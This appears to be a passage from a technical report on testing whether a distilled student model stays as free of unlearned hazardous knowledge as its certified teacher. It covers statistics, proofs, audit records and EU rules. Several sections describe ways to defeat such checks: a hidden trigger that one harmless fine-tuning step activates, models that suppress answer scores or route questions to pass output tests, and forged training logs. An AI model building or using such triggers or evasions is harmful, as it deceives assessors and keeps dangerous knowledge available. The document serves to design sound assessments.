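For the released file, one student is enough. It doesn't matter that another training run might have produced a worse model if nobody is going to release that model. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions and, for attacks that involve training, from random variation between attack runs. If s is the standard deviation between runs on the same model and the assessor attacks each model R times, then approximately

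SE² = p/n + 2s²/R

Suppose the final test uses 662 cybersecurity questions, a third of the WMDP set, with 20% disagreement and a 5-point margin. Reaching 80% power takes about two attack runs per model if s is 1 point, eight if it is 2 points and 18 if it is 3. Two runs are too few to estimate s, so the assessor first needs a pilot with several runs on each model. Neither Singh nor Yang and Yeung give a standard number, and there probably cannot be one, because s will depend on the model and the attack.

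The developer has to choose which student model to submit before the test. A single student just at the margin has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer trains ten such students and submits whichever one passes, the chance rises to about 40%, assuming the ten results are independent. The assessor can remove this advantage by testing the chosen student on new questions.

Supporting a claim about the procedure requires testing many students. If every student tested passes, the developer needs five to conclude with 95% confidence that at least half of all students made this way would pass, 14 to conclude that at least 80% would, and 29 to conclude that at least 90% would. Few developers would run 29 distillations when each one can cost as much as pretraining, so testing every released file will usually be cheaper.

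A claim about the average student requires fewer runs. If the standard deviation between students is 2 points, the upper limit for the average is 3.4 points above the observed mean with three students, 1.9 points above it with five and 1.2 with ten. The average is useful for research on whether distillation helps, but users receive one particular student, which can be bad even when the average is good.

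Singh's controlled experiment shows how misleading a single run can be. It compared GPTQ with another compression method, AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Both methods use a small sample of text to adjust the compressed weights, and Singh repeated each comparison with five different samples. In five of the eight comparisons, the choice of sample changed which method did better. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the choice of sample mattered more than the choice of questions. Averages over the five samples were steadier, though Singh cautions that this does not show that five are enough. Distilling a student from random weights involves far more chance than compressing a finished model, so one student per method is weak evidence for preferring one method over another.

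### A student that the test should fail

If a non-inferiority test cannot detect the removed knowledge, every student passes, however large the sample. The FDA discusses the same problem in drug trials, where similar results for two drugs can mean that both worked or that neither did. A trial has "assay sensitivity" if it could have detected a real difference of a given size.

Careless measurement also makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, because it makes the new drug and the old one look alike. In a trial meant to show that a drug is better, the same carelessness hides the benefit and the trial fails. The equivalent mistakes with language models could be an attack that stops too early or a prompt in the wrong format. In one case Singh saw, changing only the rule that extracts a model's final answer from its text moved its score on a set of mathematics problems from 23% to 57%. A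 bad extraction rule could give teacher and student the same low score.

Drug researchers often have to argue from past trials that their own trial was sensitive enough, because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The EMA regards a third group on placebo as the direct check where ethics allow it. Models don't raise this ethical problem, so the assessor can run every test, not only the probes, on a positive control: the student distilled from the original model, which still has the knowledge. If this student scores no worse than the certified teacher, the tests can't show that the real student is as free of the knowledge as its teacher.

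Yang and Yeung checked their screen on models they knew to have or lack the facts. It rejected the model that had learned the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference model, which was never taught them, in 44. They also built a harder control, a system that sends any prompt naming a forgotten subject to a model without the facts and every other prompt to the model with them. The screen rejected this system in 35 cases. A simpler trick, lowering the scores of the correct answers, passed the screen more often. Having no misses in 45 cases is a good result, but the cases come from only nine models, and even if they were independent, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of 6%.

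A control with all of the knowledge shows only that the test can detect a gross failure. The certificate depends on whether the test can detect amounts near the margin, so the assessor also needs students with a little of the knowledge. One way is to plant several hundred invented facts in the original model, unlearn most of them, and distil students from versions that keep 2%, 5% and 10%. The certificate should report the test's sensitivity as the smallest amount it reliably detects. If that amount is above the margin, a pass doesn't establish the claim. This calibrates the test only for invented facts, which may be easier to detect than a skill spread across many parts of a subject.

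### Drift over successive distillations

Developers may distil a student from a student. If each generation only has to be no more than m points worse than the one before, then after k generations the last model may be up to

k · m

points worse than the certified teacher. With a 3-point margin, five generations could take the score on the removed knowledge from 27% to 42% with every test passed correctly. Statisticians know the same effect in drug trials as biocreep. According to the FDA, heart-drug trials commonly require a new drug to keep at least half the benefit of the old one. If each new drug then became the standard for the next, the third in line might keep only an eighth.

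Drift of this size is the worst case. Some generations may know less about the removed subject than their predecessors, so the errors can cancel. But the errors are not purely random, since a developer who picks the most capable student each time may keep picking those that know slightly more about everything, including the removed subject.

Splitting the 3-point margin into 0.6 points for each of five generations is a poor solution. The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the margin, so each test would need 25 times as many, or about 34,000 at 20% disagreement. Comparing every generation directly with the original certified teacher at the full 3-point margin needs far fewer questions. More distant models may disagree more often, which raises the number, but even at 37.5% disagreement it is about 2,580. This approach requires the developer to keep the certified teacher's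 weights and the assessor to rerun the teacher whenever the attacks improve, because a score recorded under weaker attacks would not be a fair standard for a new student.

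## What can be proved: guarantees that pass to a student and limits on any test

Unlike a test, a proof could cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Such a proof exists for teachers that meet a strict mathematical definition, and it extends to their students, but no full-size language model is known to meet that definition. Other proofs show that an assessor can conclude little from prompts, output scores or the final weights alone.

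### A guarantee that survives distillation

The definition is the formal meaning of "certified unlearning" mentioned at the start. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, call it certified removal. With U for the unlearned model and R for one retrained without the forget set, it requires that, for every set τ of possible models,

Pr(U ∈ τ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ τ) + δ

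and that the same holds with U and R exchanged. The exchange rules out over-suppression too, since a model that avoids a subject unnaturally would be easy to recognise.

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use a slightly different comparison. They also run the unlearning procedure on R, with nothing to delete, so that any random noise it adds appears in both models.

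Now suppose the developer distils U into a student with random starting weights, and an attacker later fine-tunes that student. The guarantee carries over in five steps:

1. Fix every random choice in the distillation and the attack, such as the starting weights and the order of the texts. Each possible teacher then leads to one definite attack score.
2. Choose a bad outcome, for example that the attack recovers more than half of the forgotten answers. Let τ be the set of all teachers that lead to it.
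3. The bad outcome happens exactly when the teacher is in τ. Its probability is therefore Pr(U ∈ τ) with the unlearned teacher and Pr(R ∈ τ) with the retrained one.
4. The definition holds for every set of models, including this τ, so the first probability is at most e^ε times the second, plus δ.
5. This is true whatever the random choices were, so it is also true on average over them.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, prove that any further processing of an unlearned model preserves its unlearning guarantee, provided the unlearning method stores no extra information about the training data. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) gives a short proof of the same kind and notes that later fine-tuning does not weaken the guarantee.

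If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.00001, and an attack succeeds on 2% of the students distilled from retrained teachers, then it succeeds on at most about 2.2% of those distilled from unlearned teachers. We can know this without running the attack or training the comparison students. If ε is 3, the limit rises to 40%, so a certificate with a large ε guarantees little.

Some mistakes in distillation make the guarantee useless. If the corpus contains facts from the forget set, the inequality still holds, but the comparison student was also trained on those facts and is no longer clean. If the student starts from the original model's weights or trains on texts the original model generated, the proof fails at step 3 because the outcome no longer depends on the teacher alone.

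The guarantee still holds if the attacker uses forgotten texts, because the comparison student, whose teacher never trained on the data, undergoes the same attack. The guarantee implies that the real student relearns about as slowly as the comparison student.

Certified removal covers training records, not the facts in them. If a retained textbook explains the same procedure as a deleted paper, a model retrained without the paper may still know the procedure, and so may the unlearned model and its student.

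### Why large language models have no such guarantee

Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models with a convex loss, which has no false low points where training could get stuck. They add a penalty on large weights so that there is exactly one best set of weights, and they can estimate how far it moves when an example is deleted. Random noise then hides the remaining error. In one test, a linear classifier trained on features from a public image model could forget more than 10,000 images before it needed retraining. Making this possible lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

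Because a language model's loss is not convex, deleting one document could lead training to quite different weights, and nobody can calculate in advance how different. *SoK* (2026), a survey, calls this a key barrier and lists several attempts to overcome it. One baseline in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) limits the size of the weights and then adds random noise. This works for any network, but the noise has to be large enough to mask the largest possible difference between two models, and that much noise can destroy much of what the network learned.

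A guarantee can also be too general to be useful. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) considers guarantees that must hold whatever weights the model starts from, including random ones. If the procedure produced a good model from random weights in T steps, a developer could train one from scratch in T steps, so unlearning would be no faster than retraining. The paper therefore replaces the worst-case requirement with a limit on the distance between models that holds with high probability.

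Another method, in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), fully certifies noisy training only for ridge regression, a simple linear model. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that no formal approach yet gives practical guarantees at the scale of large language models.

A large forget set is a further obstacle. For convex losses, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) of n training examples without much loss of accuracy, where d is the number of weights. Methods based on differential privacy, which limits the influence of every training example in advance, can delete only about n/d^(1/2). With a billion weights, and ignoring constants, the first is about one example in 180 and the second about one in 32,000. These figures do not apply directly to language models, but they show why a method that can delete one person's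 records may be unable to delete a whole subject.

Retraining without the forget set satisfies the definition of unlearning exactly, with ε and δ both zero. A developer who trains the teacher on filtered data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore needs no further proof for the distillation step. The remaining risk is that the filter missed material it should have removed, which neither retraining nor distillation corrects.

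In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) gives a way to predict how a never-taught model would behave without training one. The developer stores extra information during training and later uses it to estimate what any chosen score would have been without some of the examples. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if training is "stable", which roughly means that small changes in the data have limited and predictable effects. Ignoring other factors, an error of ε requires storing on the order of 1/ε² models, or about 100 for an error of 0.1.

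So far, the evidence for stability comes from a small set of experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model. The simplest version of the theorem also covers only a small, fixed number of deleted examples, and deleting more requires a stronger assumption. If the method scaled up, an assessor could estimate the score of a never-taught reference without anyone training it, but the developer would still need another way to produce a clean model.

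### How much information a student can contain

A weaker guarantee applies to every student. Let F be the forgotten facts, T the teacher's weights, C the distillation corpus, S₀ the student's starting weights and S its final weights. The remaining random choices in training have nothing to do with F. Then

I(F; S) ≤ I(F; T, C, S₀)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result that no computation can add information about F that its inputs did not contain.

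Kaleem's experiment uses 48 invented people. If each birth city is a random choice from 12, specifying one city takes about 3.6 bits and specifying all 48 takes about 172 bits. If the corpus and the starting weights are unrelated to these choices, the student can contain no more information about the cities than the teacher's weights do.

The inputs have to be assessed together, because a student can combine information that is harmless in each one alone. Suppose unlearning has removed the name of the town where a data centre is located from the teacher, but not the fact that the data centre stands next to a certain museum. The corpus never mentions the data centre but gives the museum's address. A student that learns from both could work out the town, even though neither source reveals it alone.

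The limit does not guarantee that a fresh student will test at least as clean as its teacher, because it depends on what the teacher's weights contain, not on what the teacher displays. Kaleem's suppressed anchors, for example, did not output the facts but still held them in their weights. With such a teacher, the limit is the full 172 bits, which would allow the student to learn every city.

A student that copies only outputs is more tightly limited, because its knowledge can come only from the teacher's outputs on the corpus, the corpus itself and the starting weights. But those outputs can still contain far more information than a test records. In Lee and colleagues' Gemma experiment, the distillation data was 300 million tokens long, and the model gives a probability to each of roughly 256,000 possible tokens at every position, which makes about 77 trillion probabilities. A biology test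 of 1,273 four-option questions records at most two bits per answer, or about 2,500 bits in all. A clean test result therefore places almost no limit on what the student could learn from its teacher.

The inequality also doesn't measure how easily an attacker can recover the information. A student might contain no more information than its teacher but store it in a form that fine-tuning recovers faster. An assessor can use the argument to identify where knowledge could have come from, but still needs to run attacks to compare how easily it can be recovered from each model.

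### Models that look the same until the next update

Even unlimited prompting cannot show how a model will behave after fine-tuning. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* for a chosen set of forbidden answers and a chosen set of training examples, which can be entirely harmless. They start with a model that never gives a forbidden answer, before or after training on those examples, and construct a second model that responds identically to every prompt before training. After one training step on the same examples, the second model gives a forbidden answer.

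The proof uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. One version has w₁ = w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return the input unchanged, so no input distinguishes them.

The same harmless training step changes the second model much more than the first. We train each model for one step to return 0 when the input is 1, using a squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The first model's weights both become 0.9, so it multiplies its input by 0.81. In the second, w₁ becomes 9.99 and w₂ becomes −0.9, so it multiplies its input by about −9.

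Bakman and colleagues do this by replacing two consecutive layers, W₁ and W₂, with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix. The product stays the same, but the training step changes, and they show how to choose A so that the updated model gives a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way grows roughly in proportion to the layer's width.

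The proof assumes squared-error loss, a single-number output, and training that changes only the last two linear layers. It also assumes that the model makes some error on the training examples and that two geometric conditions hold, so that the training step can influence the forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues expect the result to extend to many other losses. The theorem shows that dangerous twins exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

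To test whether a real language model could behave this way, they trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B both to behave well before any update and to misbehave after one update on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. One experiment used the forget set of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. The table shows the models' scores on it, where 1 means full recovery of the forgotten information.

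| | Altered Llama | Altered Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0 |
| After one step on the same Alpaca examples | 1 | 1 |
| After one step on other Alpaca examples | 1 | 1 |
| After one step on Dolly, another instruction set | 1 | 0.175 |
| After one step on GSM8K, a set of maths problems | 0 | 0 |

The unmodified Llama model scored 0 throughout, and the unmodified Mistral stayed between 0.1 and 0.15. The altered models show that a hidden trigger is possible in practice. The maths results show that a relearning test using maths problems would have missed the trigger in both models. With a step size ten times smaller, the training mostly failed to produce the intended behaviour.

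The altered models did not match the originals exactly, so a broad enough set of questions might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a dishonest developer could also train on the questions from any known benchmark. They leave open whether such extreme triggers arise by accident. A milder version does arise by accident. Lee and colleagues' oracle-matching students had almost the same outputs but relearned at very different speeds, although nobody had trained either to hide anything.

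So even if a student matches its teacher on every prompt, a finding about how the teacher relearns may not hold for the student, and the assessor has to attack the student itself. However, if two teachers give identical outputs, and the developer distils both in the same way into the same random starting weights, the two students are identical. A trigger that exists only in how the teacher's weights are arranged therefore can't pass through outputs to a student that starts from random weights. The assessor would still need evidence that the student started that way, which prompting can't provide.

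### Passing every output test with the knowledge intact

Even with access to output probabilities, a test can miss knowledge that remains in a model. Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and lowered the scores of the answers they were supposed to forget by a fixed amount, leaving the knowledge in place. In 12 of their 45 cases, these models passed every test that used only outputs, including a check that those answers were about as unlikely as under the reference model that was never taught the facts.

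These models passed because the fixed reduction sometimes happened to bring the answers to about the right level. Someone who adjusted it for each case could probably pass more often, so 12 in 45 is not an estimate of how often a determined cheat would succeed. Yang and Yeung expect that a relearning attack or access to the weights would expose these models immediately. They limit their method to models that were not designed to defeat it.

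No fixed list of questions can remove this weakness, because a routing system like the one described earlier could send every question on the list to a model without the facts. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but the system could still recognise their subject.

### Facts that a clean model can work out

Another of Yang and Yeung's results concerns how much a model should forget. A model that was never taught a fact may still give it a fairly high probability if the retained data make it easy to guess. An assessor without such a model has to estimate that probability from other evidence, such as the probabilities the original model gives to comparable facts it never learned.

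Their theorem concerns rules for picking an adequately unlearned model from a set of candidates without seeing the reference model that was never taught the facts. Under two assumptions, a rule that always picks such a model exists if and only if the available evidence determines how unlikely the forgotten facts should be.

Two situations can look identical to the assessor even though the forgotten fact can be inferred from the retained data in only one of them. The right amount of forgetting differs between the two, but any rule has to make the same choice in both.

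The first assumption is that no candidate would be adequate in both situations. The second is that, among the candidates that have forgotten enough, the one closest to the original model after relearning is also close enough to the never-taught reference. Yang and Yeung describe both assumptions as strong. The theorem does not cover assessors who can examine the weights or who know how the developer trained the model.

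TOFU is their example of failure. Its answers follow recognisable patterns, so a model trained without the forget set has a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 nats on new questions that no model has learned. With the new questions as the standard, the screen rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs, and it would presumably have rejected the model trained without the forget set too. An assessor who used that standard would be requiring models to over-suppress the forgotten answers.

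Yang and Yeung also propose a way to detect such facts without retraining. They take a version of the model from before it learned the facts, put supporting evidence in the prompt, and measure how unlikely the forgotten answer still is. If the answer becomes likely, a clean model could probably infer it from similar evidence in the retained data. In a controlled experiment with 25 cases, the method's estimate of how much there was to forget had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true value, but the estimate did not predict which unlearned model would be the best choice.

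Much hazardous knowledge is probably easier to infer than a random birth city but harder to infer than TOFU's guessable answers, because ordinary biology supports many inferences about dangerous biology. A student that gives a hazardous answer may have inherited it from its teacher or worked it out. The risk to the public is the same either way. Better unlearning can help with inherited knowledge, but preventing the inference would also mean removing some ordinary biology.

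### Why proof requires training records

Certified removal is a property of a procedure, so an assessor cannot confirm it by inspecting one model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) makes the stronger point that training with or without the forgotten examples can produce the same weights.

A training step averages the changes computed from a small batch of examples, and two different batches can give almost the same average. Thudi and colleagues searched for batches that left out the forgotten example but would reproduce the training steps that had used it. A developer could put these batches in the training log, leave the model untouched and claim to have unlearned the example. The researchers conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that an outsider can verify it only by auditing how the developer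 carried it out.

This matters more for privacy than for hazardous knowledge. A person who asks a company to delete their data wants to know whether the company used it. Two identical model files are equally dangerous even if they came from different data, and attacks can measure what they reveal. A knowledge-removal certificate based on attacks therefore does not depend on the log. Any claim based on the proof above does depend on it, because the proof requires a certified teacher, a clean corpus and a fresh start.

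*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that forging is harder than it first appeared. The substitute batches from existing attacks don't match the original steps closely enough, so a careful verifier can easily detect them. Better attacks might be harder to detect. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes choosing batches with publicly verifiable randomness, so that a developer cannot pick convenient examples. It also proposes that the developer prove, without revealing the data, that no example in a batch produces nearly the same update as the forgotten ones.

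For a distilled student, the developer should record the random seed for the starting weights, digital fingerprints of the teacher and the corpus, the batch order, and regular checkpoints. The assessor can supply the seed and regenerate the starting weights from it. Thudi and colleagues' forging method keeps the starting weights and changes the reported data, so it could hide a contaminated text more easily than contaminated starting weights.

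The assessor can then replay a random sample of steps and check that each leads to the next recorded weights. If the developer forged 300 steps and the assessor replays 1% of all steps, the sample includes at least one forged step about 95% of the time. Whether replaying a forged step reveals the forgery depends on how much numerical difference the assessor tolerates, because the same step can give slightly different results on different hardware.

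## Which results would carry a certificate over and which would not

After questioning, probing and attacking both models, an assessor must decide what the results mean for the certificate. The table gives a decision for each pattern of results, assuming that pattern is the best evidence available. "Lapses" means that the student gets no certificate, while the teacher keeps its own. "Narrower scope" means that the student's certificate covers fewer attacks or makes a weaker claim than the teacher's. These rules are a proposal based on the experiments and proofs described so far, and no assessor or regulator appears to use them.

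| Result | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Student's outputs match the teacher's | Lapses | Weights can hold knowledge that outputs don't show |
| Benchmark scores tie | Lapses | Hidden and absent knowledge can give the same score |
| Probes of the student are at chance | Lapses | A model can quickly relearn facts that a probe misses |
| Damaged student relearns more slowly than its teacher | Lapses | Later training can repair the damage |
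| Smaller student relearns more slowly than its teacher | Narrower scope | An attacker gets less, but the knowledge may still be there |
| Student relearns more slowly, and references of its own size confirm that little knowledge is left | Narrower scope | The evidence covers only the kinds of attack tested |
| Student relearns at the never-taught rate, with random starting weights and a documented corpus | Carries over | The attacks and the records cover each other's gaps |
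| Student is worse than its teacher under one attack | Lapses, unless no user can run that attack | The claim has to hold attack by attack |

### Results that are not enough

Matching outputs would not be enough to carry a certificate over, even though distillation aims to produce them. The two students in the oracle-matching experiment had almost the same outputs but relearned at very different speeds. Bakman and colleagues proved that outputs cannot show how a model will respond to further training, and they conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the training update or the model's behaviour after an update.

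Ties and chance-level probe results have a similar weakness, because a test that finds no knowledge may be unable to detect it. Kaleem's RMU model, for example, passed a probe and then relearned quickly. But if the student clearly outscores its teacher on plain questions, or a probe reads more facts from the student than from the teacher, the assessor can withhold the certificate until the developer explains the difference. Inexpensive tests can therefore give early grounds for withholding a certificate, but they cannot justify extending one to the student.

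A damaged student may resist an attack only because it learns everything slowly. An attacker can train it on ordinary text first, and the developer may well do so before release. The assessor should therefore repair a copy this way until its general ability matches the teacher's, then attack that copy.

### Results that carry part or all of the certificate over

By the definition used from the start, a small student is "at least as clean" as its teacher if an attacker recovers no more from it than from the teacher, whatever the reason. The narrower certificate can establish this if the result holds at equal compute as well as equal numbers of steps. It cannot establish that the student lacks the knowledge, because a small model that has all the knowledge might also relearn more slowly than the teacher.

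Comparing the student with reference models of its own size can show how much of the removed knowledge it retains. Even if it retains little, the certificate should name the attack data and the largest training budget tested, because a model that does not recover the knowledge when trained on one kind of text may recover it when trained on another. The certificate should not cover prompting attacks unless the assessor has tested them separately.

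If training records show that the student started from random weights and include its full corpus, the assessor can rule out the starting weights as a source of removed knowledge and search the corpus for it. Attacks cannot provide this evidence, but they test what the student learned. The student's certificate could then remain valid even if the teacher lost its own, because the student's rests on a comparison with a model that was never taught the removed knowledge. The assessor would still have to test the student with whatever attack had defeated the teacher. No published experiment appears to have produced this combination of results for hazardous knowledge.

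The last row of the table needs the most judgement. Suppose the student resists fine-tuning better than its teacher, but putting five solved questions in the prompt recovers 8 points more from the student than from the teacher. The certificate does not carry over, despite the better result on fine-tuning, because anyone can type five questions. If the student is worse only when an attacker edits its internal signals, and the developer offers it only through an interface that prevents this, a certificate limited to that form of access is reasonable. That certificate would end if the developer published the weights or someone stole them.

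With a dozen attacks, a clean student may look worse than its teacher on one by chance. The assessor can allow one retest on new questions if the test plan states beforehand when a retest is permitted and how it will count.

### A minimum package

The strongest pattern in the table requires a never-taught model, and many developers will not have one. A smaller set of evidence could still support the relative claim that the student is no worse than its teacher. Six items seem necessary, because leaving out any of them allows a particular mistake:

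1. **A teacher certified against relearning.** Without this, a student could pass by being no worse than a teacher that still has the knowledge.
2. **A margin fixed beforehand.** Otherwise the developer can choose one that the student happens to meet.
3. **A positive control.** The tests must fail a student distilled from the original model, or a pass by the real student means nothing.
4. **A recovery test on the final file.** It should include both relearning attacks and prompting, because success against one does not guarantee success against the other.
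5. **An internal test.** A probe may find knowledge that the chosen attack data would not bring back.
6. **Training records.** They should identify the starting weights, the corpus, every teacher and any later training. Without them, the assessor cannot tell which routes for contamination to check.

The internal test is the weakest of the six, since probes have missed knowledge that relearning recovered. It is still worth including because it takes little compute and a positive finding is informative, but a negative finding should count as almost no evidence that the knowledge is absent.

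Even the full set of results would not show how much of the removed knowledge the student still has. The student's certificate should therefore name the teacher and present the finding as relative to it. If the teacher loses its certificate, the student's should lapse at the same time.

### A published proposal with a similar rule

The closest published proposal concerns a different kind of claim. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, set a standard for methods that are meant to make fine-tuning safer. They study models that behave one way on prompts that look like tests and another way in ordinary use. A method that claims to narrow this gap has to pass four checks:

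- The improvement is larger than sampling noise.
- It also appears on questions about new subjects.
- The changes in the weights fit the mechanism that the method's designers claim.
- The same recipe works on a second task.

A method has to pass all four checks. If nobody ran a check, the card records "missing evidence", or "undefined" if the check cannot apply, and neither counts as a pass.

None of the 46 entries in the audit passed, but this is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. Several entries were baselines, only about a third had the data for the first check, and only one method, SafeLoRA, had results for all four checks. The closest candidate narrowed the gap by 15.6 percentage points on the original 48 questions but by only 5.2 points on 300 new ones. It also reduced the model's accuracy in ordinary use by 11.9 points.

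An assessor of students could adopt the rule on missing evidence directly. A student that withstood every attack but had no record of its starting weights would get "missing evidence" instead of a certificate. The sharp drop on new questions is also a good reason to withhold some questions from the developer. The check on mechanism doesn't transfer because it compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, and a student trained from random weights has no useful earlier weights to compare.

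### Should the assessor certify the student afresh?

One could argue that an assessor should test the student as a new model, without comparing it to its teacher or relying on the teacher's certificate, because the student is a new set of weights. Research on fine-tuned models supports this view by showing that safety findings about a base model often fail to hold for models made from it.

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.6 on the main measure of unsafe behaviour, and UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine, scored 61.2. Another medical version of the same model scored 4.8, so even knowing the parent and the purpose of the fine-tuning would not have predicted the result. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its base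 model on every safety measure, although the two had the same architecture and size.

The direction of the change can also vary between tests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while three other medical model families were less safe than theirs. The two studies may have used different UltraMedical models, but their results still suggest that results on one safety test are a poor predictor of results on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores also varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up.

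*SafeTune* (2026) concludes that the developer who fine-tuned the model is usually in the best position to measure the change in safety, because the change is in the deployed checkpoint, not the released base model.

These studies measured behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, rather than knowledge, and none involved distilling an unlearned model. What a model knows may be more stable than how it behaves, since ordinary medical text does not teach it to make a pathogen. But Che and colleagues showed that harmless biology papers can restore suppressed knowledge, so relying on that stability would be unwise. The evidence strongly supports testing every released file, but it is a weaker argument against comparing the student with its teacher, which also requires attacks on the student itself.

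#### What comparison saves

The main argument for comparing the student with its teacher is that it saves compute, because it can work without a reference model that was never taught the removed knowledge. Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters, the student has 8 billion, and distillation uses 5 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 · P · D operations for P parameters and D tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also uses this approximation. Producing predictions without training takes about a third as many operations.

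| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train a never-taught reference of the student's size | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Run 100 relearning attacks on the teacher, each with 300 million tokens | 0.7 × 10²³ |
| Run the same attacks on the student | 0.01 × 10²³ |
| Distil a positive control from the original model | 42 × 10²³ |

Comparison skips the first step but adds the second, for a net saving of about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. That is only 4% of the compute needed for the positive control, which both approaches require. The control takes so much compute because the large original model has to make predictions for the entire corpus. A developer that already has a small model distilled from the original in the same way can reuse it, but others may have to settle for a shorter distillation. In either case, saving compute is a weak reason to prefer comparison.

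A better reason is that filtering the training data for a clean reference is difficult. Without a credible reference, fresh certification has no sound pass mark. An arbitrary threshold is a poor substitute, since the one Yang and Yeung used rejected almost every model that had never been taught the knowledge.

Comparing the student with its teacher also has a serious weakness, because a mistake in the teacher's certificate carries over to the student's. A developer who has a credible reference model of the student's size should therefore use it to certify the student independently. Without one, comparison with a well-tested teacher is the best available option, and the certificate should state that the assessor used this method.

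### How EU rules treat a distilled model

The European Union's AI Act has no rule on certifying the removal of knowledge, but some of its duties depend on whether a derived model counts as a new one. In its guidelines on interpreting the Act, which do not bind the courts, the European Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore defines a model broadly, treating the large pre-training run as the start of the model's lifecycle and any later development by the same company as part of the same model. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), takes this to mean that the original provider's later work never creates a new model.

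This seems to cover a student distilled by its teacher's developer, but a student that starts from random weights is a difficult case. Distilling it builds general abilities from scratch using a large amount of data, which resembles the guidelines' description of a large pre-training run. The guidelines do not specify which reading applies.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs extra risk assessment, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the 400-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 3.6 × 10²⁵. The student would therefore fall under the extra duties if it counted as part of the teacher model, but probably not if it counted as a separate model. Its own training took 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and the guidelines do not count the compute that trained the parent in a distillation. Even if the teacher's predictions count as synthetic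 training data, the total is only about 4.2 × 10²⁴. Calling the student a new model could therefore lead to less testing, whereas supporters of fresh certification want more.

The guidelines count the compute used to train any weights that a student starts from. A student built from parts of its teacher could therefore be above the threshold when one trained from scratch is below it. The rule is meant to measure compute, but it can also separate these two kinds of student, which the oracle-matching experiment found to differ in relearning.

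Under another rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Most fine-tuning falls below this level, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The threshold does not work as a test of whether removed knowledge has returned, since a few fine-tuning steps can bring much of it back, though it may be a sensible way to divide paperwork.

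Regulators could instead look at how a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, describes two approaches. One compares capabilities or individual answers directly, and the other uses proxies such as the amount of fine-tuning, compute and data. Comparing individual answers would catch a student that has the same total score as its teacher but gets different facts right. But it would miss a student that gives the same answers as its teacher and relearns the removed knowledge faster.

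#### The code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The nearest existing equivalent to carrying a certificate over is in the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment. The comparison has three main conditions:

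- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, and has no other reasonable grounds, that would suggest a material increase in risk.

A model with this status does not need an independent external evaluation, partly for reasons of cost. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code does not require companies to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

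These conditions are too weak for an unlearned teacher and its student. The second requires only that the student match the teacher on benchmarks. The third could exclude a student that relearns faster than its teacher, but only if the company knows about the difference. The comparison does not require the relearning attack that would reveal it. The code's rules for testing safeguards do mention fine-tuning attacks, and adding such an attack to the conditions for "similarly safe" status would solve much of the problem.

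If a reference model loses its status, the code gives the company six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. That is too long for a student with public weights, because people can keep copying the weights in the meantime and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Who could run the tests

If the developer publishes the student's weights, any competent laboratory can attack and probe the student. The teacher, the original model and the training records remain inside the company, so the comparison is possible only if the developer grants access. Two leading developers announced terms for outside evaluators in late 2026.

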